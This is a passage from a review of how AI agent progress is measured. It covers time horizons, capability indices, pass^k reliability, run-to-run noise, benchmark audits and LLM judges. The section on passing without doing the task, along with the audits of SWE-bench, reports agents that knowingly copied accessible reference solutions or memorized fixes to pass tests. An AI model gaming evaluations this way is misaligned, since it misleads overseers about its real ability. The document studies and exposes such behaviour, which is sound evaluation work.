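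The last two rows are compatible because, if every human time is wrong by the same factor c, every horizon is also wrong by c. On a logarithmic scale, this shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. An error of that size matters much more to someone deciding whether to give an agent a particular job than to a forecaster.

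An error that grows with the length of the task would tilt the line. Suppose the correct time for a task is $c\,t^a$ instead of t. Then

$$\log h_{\text{correct}} = \log c + a \log h$$

and the correct doubling time is the published one divided by a. This could happen if METR's strongest professionals attempted the hardest tasks, since the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, a would be above 1, and progress would be faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

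The choice of tasks and the fitting method also add uncertainty. Changing the task suite cut the post-2023 doubling time by 21%, more than any variation in ErnestScribbler's analysis. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting a mistake in regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme fits, had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% while affecting earlier ones less. It noted that results become more sensitive to such choices as the suite saturates. Horizons still grow exponentially in all of these checks, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that they do.

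### Accuracy over the same years

Accuracy on one fixed test can't track growth like this for long. Suppose horizons quadruple at regular intervals, from 7.5 minutes to 128 hours. By the curve above, success on two-hour tasks would rise from 8% to 23%, 50%, 77%, 92% and 97%. Progress would seem to speed up and then stall, even though the horizon grew at a constant rate. These two-hour tasks are agentic, so the problem is their narrow range of difficulty, not the use of accuracy.

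The research group Epoch AI avoids the problem by combining many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) spells out a common version of the model, which Epoch used for a separate index of mathematics questions:

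$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers question } j \text{ correctly}) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A program finds the values that best fit the observed results. New models don't have to be run on every old test, because models run on both old and new tests put both on the same scale. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the mathematics index to make it comparable with the main one.

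A small example shows how this affects gains. Three models have abilities of 1, 2 and 3, and take an easy test (b = 0) and a hard one (b = 3), with a = 1 for both:

| Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |

The one-point rise in ability from the second model to the third increases accuracy by 7 points on the easy test and 23 points on the hard one.

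Epoch used this approach to test whether progress has sped up. It compared four measures from 2023 onwards: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted later results, mainly over the following six months.

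Progress accelerated on three of the measures. Two straight lines fitted them best, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

These results don't split by whether a benchmark is standard or agentic. The mathematics index, which consists of short-answer questions scored by accuracy, accelerated along with METR's horizons. The exception was WeirdML, which tests whether models can write working programs. Epoch suggests that developers may not have trained models for WeirdML's unusual restrictions, whereas mathematics and programming are natural targets for training because a computer can easily check the answers. If that is right, progress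 on a benchmark depends more on what developers trained the models to do than on whether the tasks take many steps.

### Can standard tests predict agentic scores?

If one general ability determined performance on everything, a well-designed set of short questions would also track progress on agentic tasks, and standard benchmarks would miss much less than Zhou and colleagues thought. Some evidence supports the idea of a single general ability. In METR's original data, models tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. Nguyen and Fithian reproduced METR's horizons using a single number per model. Naam describes how forecasters also use scores on the capabilities index to estimate METR horizons for models that METR hasn't measured.

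However, the first two results come from within one suite of software tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether reading comprehension or mathematics predicts agentic performance. Nguyen and Fithian assume that one number per model is enough and don't test whether two would work better.

Newer models tend to be better at most things, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate strongly across models from several years, even if their gains had different causes. A stricter test would compare models released at about the same time, or predict future models' agentic scores from their standard scores. Epoch did not find an acceleration on WeirdML, which is weak evidence against a single ability, because a general acceleration should have appeared there too.

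A high rank on a general index also doesn't show that an agent is good enough for a given job. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on Epoch's index in November 2026, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither did real tasks to the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Even a perfect general factor across models would not settle the claim by Zhou and colleagues, because they kept the model the same and changed the agent built around it. A new tool or a better sequence of steps can improve an agent's work on long tasks without affecting the model's answers to short questions. METR saw some such effect when it ran the same tasks on two evaluation systems with different scaffolds. GPT-4o's estimated horizon was 9.2 minutes on the older system and 6.0 minutes on the newer one. Part of that gap is noise, but a statistical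 test showed that GPT-4o and o3 scored higher on the older system. Standard tests could therefore track progress in models well without detecting progress in scaffolds.

### Scores that only rank

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection to comparing gains, which is that no measure of AI capability has an interval scale. A thermometer has one, since one degree is always the same difference in temperature. A higher benchmark score is usually evidence that a model is better, but a small rise might reflect a huge improvement in capability or a trivial one.

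The objection also applies to item response theory. In the example with abilities of 1, 2 and 3, the steps are equal only because the formula assumes a logistic curve. Somebody could relabel the abilities 1, 2 and 10 and stretch the curve to match. The second step would then be eight times as large as the first, but the predicted test results would be exactly the same, so test results alone can't show which labels are right.

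If Lewis is right, the claim that gains are larger on complex tasks has no definite meaning until someone chooses a unit. The three measures of gain in the 2024 experiment gave conflicting results because each implied a different unit. Part of the claim about stability still holds, because whether a change helped or hurt on each test depends only on the order of the scores. But the claim that gains vary little in size requires a common unit.

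Human time is the most promising candidate because hours, unlike F1 points, have a meaning outside the test. An employer can work out what 8 hours of a programmer's time costs. In principle, researchers could also time people on HotpotQA questions and on programming games, then compare how fast models' time horizons grow on each.

But human time is an inconsistent measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch means that multiplying human time by the same factor does not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Human time also depends on who does the work. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A horizon of two hours measured against the contractors would be 7 to 24 minutes against the maintainers. In some fields, human time hardly predicts AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite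 METR's own finding of a low correlation on video understanding, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Progress in time horizons can be measured in doublings or in hours, and steps that are equal in one measure can be unequal in the other. Going from 30 minutes to 2 hours is two doublings, and so is going from 2 hours to 8 hours, but the first step adds 1.5 hours and the second adds 6. Doublings suit forecasters who want a straight line, while hours are closer to what an employer saves.

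METR's data allow a rough test of whether agents are improving more on complex, realistic tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* rated its longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR also reports similar exponential trends in other fields, though time horizons differ greatly between them.

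SWE-bench Verified is an apparent exception, with time horizons that doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. But its human times are annotators' guesses at how long each task would take an engineer who already knew the code, and METR found that the guesses were especially low for the easiest tasks. These low guesses make weaker models' horizons too short and make growth look too fast, so they probably explain at least part of the difference.

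## Repeated runs: is progress on agentic tasks steadier?

Many of the gains described so far come from one or a few attempts at each task. People who use an agent every day also need to know how reliably it can repeat a success, which they can't learn from an average score. Running the same agent several times on the same tasks measures this, and also shows how big a gain has to be before it is more than luck.

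### Two agents with the same average

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose two agents both have a success rate of 70%:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a 70% chance on every task | 70% | 99% | 24% |
| always solves seven tasks in ten and never the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The first agent is better for users who can recognize a failure and try again, while the second is better for those who can't, especially once they know which tasks not to give it.

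Researchers estimate pass^k much as they do pass@k, from n attempts at each task of which c succeed, averaged over the tasks:

$$\text{pass}^\wedge k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 6 successes in 8 attempts, pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising 75% to the fourth power gives 32%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average.

If the average success rate is $p$, pass^k can lie anywhere between $p^k$ and $p$, so agents with nearly the same average can differ considerably in reliability. On the leaderboard of CAR-bench, which tests in-car assistants, GPT-5.2 succeeds 68% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 67%. When an agent must succeed in all three runs, GPT-5.2 drops to 53% and Claude Opus 4.6 to 58%.

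### τ-bench and its successors

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k because a customer service agent has to treat the same request the same way every time. In one of its 115 retail tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. A language model plays the customer and words the request differently in each run. At the end, a program compares the shop's database with the only correct final state.

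GPT-4o, the best agent of the time, succeeded on 61.2% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If its chance of success had been 61.2% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Part of the variation came from differences in how the simulated customer phrased its requests, and real customers vary in this way too.

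The next version, *τ²-Bench* (2025), added telecom support tasks, in which both the customer and the agent can make changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 49% of telecom attempts, about the same as on the airline tasks. But its pass^k fell faster on telecom as k increased, so two agentic tests with similar averages also differed in consistency.

Current scores are much higher, though most listings leave out repeated runs. On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 led the airline tasks on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page at 80.0%. OpenRouter uses the test to compare the companies that host models, so this isn't a ranking of the best models available. The newer banking tasks in Sierra's *τ³-Bench* are harder. The agent has to find the right policy among 698 documents and then take the right steps in the right order. In March, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) reported a best result of about 25.5%,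 and reliability fell sharply over repeated trials. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%.

The best score has doubled, but the listing doesn't include pass^k, so it doesn't show whether agents now solve the additional tasks every time or only about half the time. Sierra found that some models were much more consistent than models with higher scores, so ranking by pass^k could also change the order of the leaders.

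### Reliability and accuracy over two years

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy. They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and broke them down into twelve measures:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps in a similar order, and cost about the same.
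- **Robustness:** whether the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm results.

The overall score averages the first three. Safety stays separate, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would otherwise get a good average.

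Fifteen models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, each attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 from GAIA and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after an audit found errors in the other 24. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

The pattern depends a good deal on which part of reliability one looks at. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google's models, which belongs to the same project, allows a comparison of Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash:

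| Measure | GAIA | Gap closed | τ-bench | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.7% to 79.2% | 61% | 59.0% to 80.8% | 53% |
| Overall reliability | 0.74 to 0.84 | 38% | 0.72 to 0.86 | 50% |
| Consistency | 0.70 to 0.75 | 17% | 0.75 to 0.78 | 12% |
| Predictability | 0.64 to 0.80 | 44% | 0.60 to 0.82 | 55% |
| Robustness | 0.87 to 0.96 | 69% | 0.82 to 0.97 | 83% |

For this pair, reliability on τ-bench nearly kept up with accuracy. Consistency is what lagged, on both benchmarks.

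However, the consistency score has a property that makes it a poor guide to progress. For outcomes, it is the average over tasks of

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that an agent solves in all five runs scores 1, and so does a task that it never solves. Three successes in five score 0.04. Imagine an agent that always solves four tasks out of ten and never solves the others. Its consistency is a perfect 1. If an improvement gives it a 60% chance on each of the other six tasks, its accuracy rises from 40% to 76% and its pass^5 from 40% to 45%, but its consistency falls to about 0.42. Nobody would prefer the old agent.

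This may also explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more. Smaller models may also fail more consistently, which they think happens on GAIA's hardest tasks. Agents can therefore become more dependable even if their consistency grows slowly, and pass^k would be a better measure of that improvement.

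Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy while agents still fail often. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails would be reliable, but point out that current agents are far from that. At 80% accuracy, pass^5 can be anything from 33% to 80%, so accuracy is a poor guide to it. At 99% the range is only 95% to 99%, so there is much less reason to measure reliability separately.

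Their results come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero wherever they could. Agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested.

### The same gap on easy questions

Models are inconsistent on short tasks too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model answers each question in a single turn, without tools.

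The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. All five could get each family right at least some of the time, so the lower scores reflect inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

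Some of this drop is unavoidable. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each answer gets four in a row right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so their exam overrepresents questions that models sometimes get wrong. The gap would presumably be smaller on ordinary easy questions. Still, the gap shows that a standard benchmark scored by accuracy can miss unreliability, as an agentic one can, and that repeated runs reveal it in both.

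### How far scores move when nothing changes

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* provides the largest measurement of variation between runs, covering 60,000 attempts at the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.8 points.

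Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because the hardware and software that run a model introduce small numerical differences. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed, and put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

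Results on single tasks vary far more than the averages do. In the six SWE-agent runs by Yang and colleagues, the score stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%, or about 54 of the 300 bugs per run, but across all six runs the agent fixed 98 different bugs. In a more extreme case from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, three runs on one task from identical starting states scored between 0 and 0.679 out of 1.

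In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a single task, in which an agent receives a working program that predicts late flights and tries to improve it. The score is the chance that the final program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. Six combinations of agent and model each made 52 attempts.

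The median standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, while the best and worst combinations differed by only 0.0095 on average. Comparing two of these agents on the same model with three runs each would have ranked the weaker one higher 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking them reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Switching to a larger model raised the average score by 0.0091. Over 156 runs, that difference is far too large to be chance, but in a single run of each model, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time.

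### When a gain is more than noise

Suppose a new version of an agent raises the success rate on 100 tasks from 60 to 66. If the two scores came from separate random samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100} + \frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{100}} \approx 0.068$$

or about 7 points, which is more than the gain itself. But both versions normally attempt the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking only at tasks where the result changed. If the new version gained 10 tasks and lost 4, the standard error is

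$$\frac{\sqrt{10 + 4 - (10-4)^2/100}}{100} \approx 0.037$$

or 3.7 points. That is nearly twice as precise, but the 95% interval still runs from about −1 to +13 points, so the gain could be zero. If the new version had gained 6 tasks and lost none, the same 6-point rise would have passed the usual test. Publishing which tasks changed costs nothing and can settle a question that two averages leave open.

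Repeating the runs shows how easily 14 results can change. If an agent always solves 40 of the 100 tasks, never solves 20, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 40, running it twice without changing anything will give different results on about 20 tasks.

There are two sources of noise here, and different remedies for each. For N tasks and R runs of each, the variance of an agent's average score is

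$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{R}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the agent's chance of solving task i and the bar denotes an average over tasks. The left-hand term comes from the choice of tasks, because another sample might have been easier or harder. The right-hand term comes from luck within each run. More runs shrink only the luck, whereas more tasks shrink both.

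The luck term can be calculated from published results, because the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ equals pass@2 minus pass@1. SWE-agent's pass@2 was 23.89% and its pass@1 was 17.94%, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points for a single run on the 300 bugs. The six actual runs varied by only about 0.5 points, which is unusually little. The choice of bugs contributes a standard error of 1.7 points, and the total is 2.2 points, the square root of the sum of their squares. Averaging six runs reduces the total only to 1.8.

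Which of these figures matters depends on the question. If the question is whether a new version does better on these particular 300 bugs, the only uncertainty comes from chance differences between runs, and enough runs will give an answer. With the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* calculates that it takes about 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. Judging whether the new version is better at fixing bugs in general adds uncertainty from the choice of bugs, which rerunning the same ones can't reduce.

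Neither term covers tasks of a different kind. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) automatically generated new tasks for the three domains of τ²-Bench (an airline, a shop and a telephone company), with vaguer customers and misleading database records. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 82–94% on the original tasks to 28–61% on the new ones. Keren and colleagues made these tasks hard on purpose, so the drop isn't a fair estimate of sampling error. But a standard error of 3 or 4 points would not have led anyone to expect a drop that large within the same domains. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka saw a milder drop without trying to make their test harder. On flights from the following year, the improved programs kept only a third of their gain.

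### Three meanings of "stable"

If stable means that a change helps on every task, the evidence is against Zhou and colleagues, because teams of agents raised performance on some agentic benchmarks and lowered it on others. Noise can also make a gain look like a loss. If each version gets a single run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a change that truly adds 2 points everywhere will look like a loss about one time in six. Neither a mixture of small gains and losses nor a short row of small gains therefore proves whether a method is steady or erratic.

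Stable could also mean that gains are similar in size across tasks. Agentic benchmarks are small, so measured gains would vary more on them even if a method helped equally everywhere. But the swings between agent teams are much too large for benchmark size to explain, so the claim that agentic progress is steadier fails under this definition too.

The evidence is thinnest on stability across repeated runs. A proper comparison would run the same agents repeatedly on agentic and standard benchmarks of equal size and similar average score, and none of these studies did that. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* predicts that results will vary more on longer tasks, because an early difference has more steps to grow, but does not test this. Rabanser and colleagues came closest to a test by comparing GAIA's difficulty levels. As tasks got harder, the cost of a run became less predictable for most models,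 while success became more consistent for some models and less consistent for others.

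## Audits of agentic benchmarks: when a gain is an error of measurement

Running an agent many times averages out luck, but it doesn't correct a faulty grader. If the tests for a task reject a correct repair, they will reject it on every run. Since 2025, several groups have re-examined the tasks, graders and trajectories behind published scores to check whether agents were correctly marked as passing or failing.

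### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a trustworthy score. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to test. It has outcome validity if a passing grade means the agent completed the task.

The airline tasks of τ-bench lacked task validity, because an agent could pass many of them without knowing any airline rules. In 38% of the tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returned nothing therefore scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

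KernelBench, which tests the ability to write programs for graphics processors, lacked outcome validity. Its grader ran each program on random numbers, but always in arrays of the same shape and memory layout. Some programs passed even though they would have failed on other arrays, so the benchmark overstated the rate of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues combined the two conditions with rules for reporting results in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they applied to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. SWE-Lancer's tests were so poorly protected that an agent could score 100% without completing a single task. Other errors understated performance. In the browser section of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46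 tasks, and one agent's score there was 28 points too low.

### The effect of grading errors on a gain

An error in a score is not necessarily an error in a gain, because the same mistake may affect both versions of an agent. Let s be the true success rate, f the share of failures that the grader wrongly passes, and g the share of successes that it wrongly fails. The measured rate m is

$$m = (1-g)\,s + f\,(1-s) = f + (1-f-g)\,s$$

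If f and g are the same for both versions, subtracting one score from the other gives

$$\Delta m = (1-f-g)\,\Delta s$$

Constant errors therefore shrink a gain. Errors that change along with the agent can inflate it, or produce one from nothing:

| Case | True success | f | g | Measured success | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 40% to 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% to 60% | 20 points |
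| Constant errors | 40% to 60% | 10% | 20% | 38% to 52% | 14 points |
| Agent gets better only at satisfying the checker | 40% to 40% | 5% to 40% | 0% | 43% to 64% | 21 points |
| Agent learns requirements that the task doesn't state | 40% to 40% | 0% | 20% to 5% | 32% to 38% | 6 points |

With constant error rates, the measured starting score is nearly right (38% instead of 40%), but the measured gain is 30% too small. An audit that compared only score levels, not gains, would probably miss this.

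*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of g. Two language models reviewed the screenshots and actions from 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and two groups of people also reviewed 104 of these attempts. The agent had actually succeeded in 10.7% of the 150 attempts, and the task itself was broken in another 4.7%. For example, one OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The error rate ranged from 0 of 24 attempts on WorkArena, which checks database records, to 5 of 23 on WebArena and AssistantBench.

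The 10.7% is a share of recorded failures, whereas g is a share of genuine successes. On a benchmark where an agent scores 40%, 10.7% would mean that the grader rejected 6.4 good attempts in every 100. If all the recorded passes were genuine, the agent really succeeded 46.4 times in every 100, and g is about 14%. As agents improve, a larger share of their remaining failures is likely to come from faults in the test. For example, if g stays at 14% and the agent really succeeds 90% of the time, it would score 77%, and 56% of its recorded failures would be grading errors.

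### SWE-bench Verified and its replacements

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, keeping 500 of 1,699 SWE-bench problems after three experts had reviewed each one. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 could not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

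In about a third of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a fix that used any other name failed. In 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

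About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. An agent that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so a best score of 80.9% left little room to measure real gains.

The other fault was contamination, meaning that a model has seen test problems or their answers in training. SWE-bench uses public code that many AI developers train on. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns per problem, and all three reproduced some original fixes or details of the problem text. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, but GPT-5.2 mentioned it in its reasoning, along with the software version that introduced it.

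Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole six-month rise in the best score. This doesn't prove that contamination caused the rise, since earlier models may also have solved some of them. But memorization can lower g on problems whose tests are too strict, producing a gain without any improvement in programming. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

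OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a set of longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after another audit. Investigating agents and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken. Human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

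The score of 80.3% is suspiciously high. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests miss incomplete fixes, but the agents put only 4.1% of tasks in that group and the engineers 9.4%. An agent that passed all of these and every sound task would score 75% to 77%. The rest of the 80.3% must have come from tasks with overly strict tests or with vague or misleading instructions. The model may have passed those by guessing what the tests required, remembering it or finding it somewhere.

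Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement:

- **SWE-Marathon** has 20 very long software tasks. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), no agent succeeded in more than 30% of attempts, and the researchers checked all 1,300 runs for cheating.
- **Real-SWE** uses private company code to avoid contamination. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 38.8%, according to Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026). With only ten tasks, the standard error could be as high as 15 points.
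- **SWE-CoWork** sets 101 assignments in a simulated company where 26 colleagues hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but fully completed under 8% of the assignments, as Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests*, reports.

### Passing without doing the task

Agents may also pass without doing the task as intended. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing runs on five agentic benchmarks. One language model judged whether each pass was legitimate, another tried to refute that judgment, and a third settled disagreements.

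Some unearned passes show only that the grader was weak. For example, one agent stated that an artwork was number 17 on a published list, although the page it had fetched contained only the introduction. Luo and colleagues counted a pass as a violation only if evidence showed that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut and that the shortcut was relevant to the grade. In the most common type of violation, the agent found the reference solution in material that the benchmark had left accessible.

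The table shows their results on SWE-Bench Pro. Each group starts from tasks that its first two models both passed, so those two models have equal totals by design.

| Model | Tasks passed | With a confirmed violation | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 | 102 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 33 |
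| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 96 |

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, passes fell by 13 while passes without a violation rose by 19. A chart of pass rates would show a decline. The same happened on a larger scale between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

These figures don't show what the models would do elsewhere. The runs differed in how much outside material an agent could reach, so the latest models may have had fewer opportunities to copy. An agent that copied a solution might also have been able to write one. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the highest rate was much lower, at 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the error f clearly varied between models, and a correction based on one model's runs would be wrong for its successor.

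Agentic benchmarks commonly let agents find reference solutions. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says this was true of all four agentic benchmarks its developers used. Repairs need testing too. Luo and colleagues found that one repair blocked the route an agent had used but left another copy of the protected material, which one of seven new attempts reached. Three models had passed a robotics task by retrieving a published answer. After outside access was cut off, one of nine attempts succeeded, this time legitimately.

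### The same runs with different grades

Some errors lie in the software around the grader. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) reanalysed public records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard without running any agents. On 41 airline tasks from τ-bench, a general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower than one written for the benchmark. The grader ran only when a conversation ended in a certain way, and the general-purpose scaffold often ended its conversations differently, so the leaderboard graded only 51% of its attempts and stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded the rest by the benchmark's rule, the scaffold's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared.

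That correction partly overstates the agent's success, because many of the newly passed tasks only required the agent to leave the database unchanged. The success rate on tasks that required a change still rose from 28% to 33%.

Liu also found that the leaderboard had counted some costs twice. Of 134 runs, 70 were listed at exactly double their true cost and 46 at the correct cost. This error may have distorted the comparison of Browser-Use and SeeAct, where Browser-Use appeared to cost more than six times as much. If the error affected only Browser-Use, Browser-Use would still have cost about three times as much.

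Updating a grader can also change scores. τ²-Bench lets researchers grade old trajectories with new code. An announced correction moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth on the banking tasks. On the telecom tasks, the new code misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error. A developer who compared old and new scores could mistake either change for a change in the agent's ability.

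Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an agent look for flawed tasks in 168 benchmarks. Removing the tasks it flagged raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some rankings. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major flaws it reported and fully confirmed 73% of them, so some of the removed tasks were probably sound.

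### Language models as judges

Benchmarks of open-ended work often use an LLM judge because scripted tests cannot check whether a report is clear or a spreadsheet is fit for a client. In *GDP.xlsx* (2026), which covers professional workbooks, the judge receives the request and a rubric (a list of criteria). It can open the input file and run code to check claims, and it must write down its reasoning before each pass-or-fail verdict. An attempt succeeds only if it earns full marks.

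Full marks are hard to get when the judge makes mistakes. If a rubric has ten criteria and the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each one, work that meets all ten passes only about 60% of the time.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive current-generation judges with human labels. On HealthBench, which has criteria for medical chatbot replies, the judges matched the majority of human raters on 70% to 80% of verdicts. If a judge wrongly passed 25% of unmet criteria and wrongly failed 25% of met ones, its accuracy would be 75%, and a true gain of 10 points in the share of criteria met would be measured as 5 points.

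On graded scales, agreement depended on the material. For essays by language learners, the judges gave the same level as people 14% to 30% of the time, while individual human raters matched their colleagues 51% of the time. For long answers to everyday questions, the judges matched people 65% to 72% of the time, compared with 55% for individual raters. But a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer reached 68%.

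Adding judges helps less than one would hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The companies' more expensive models made many of the same errors.

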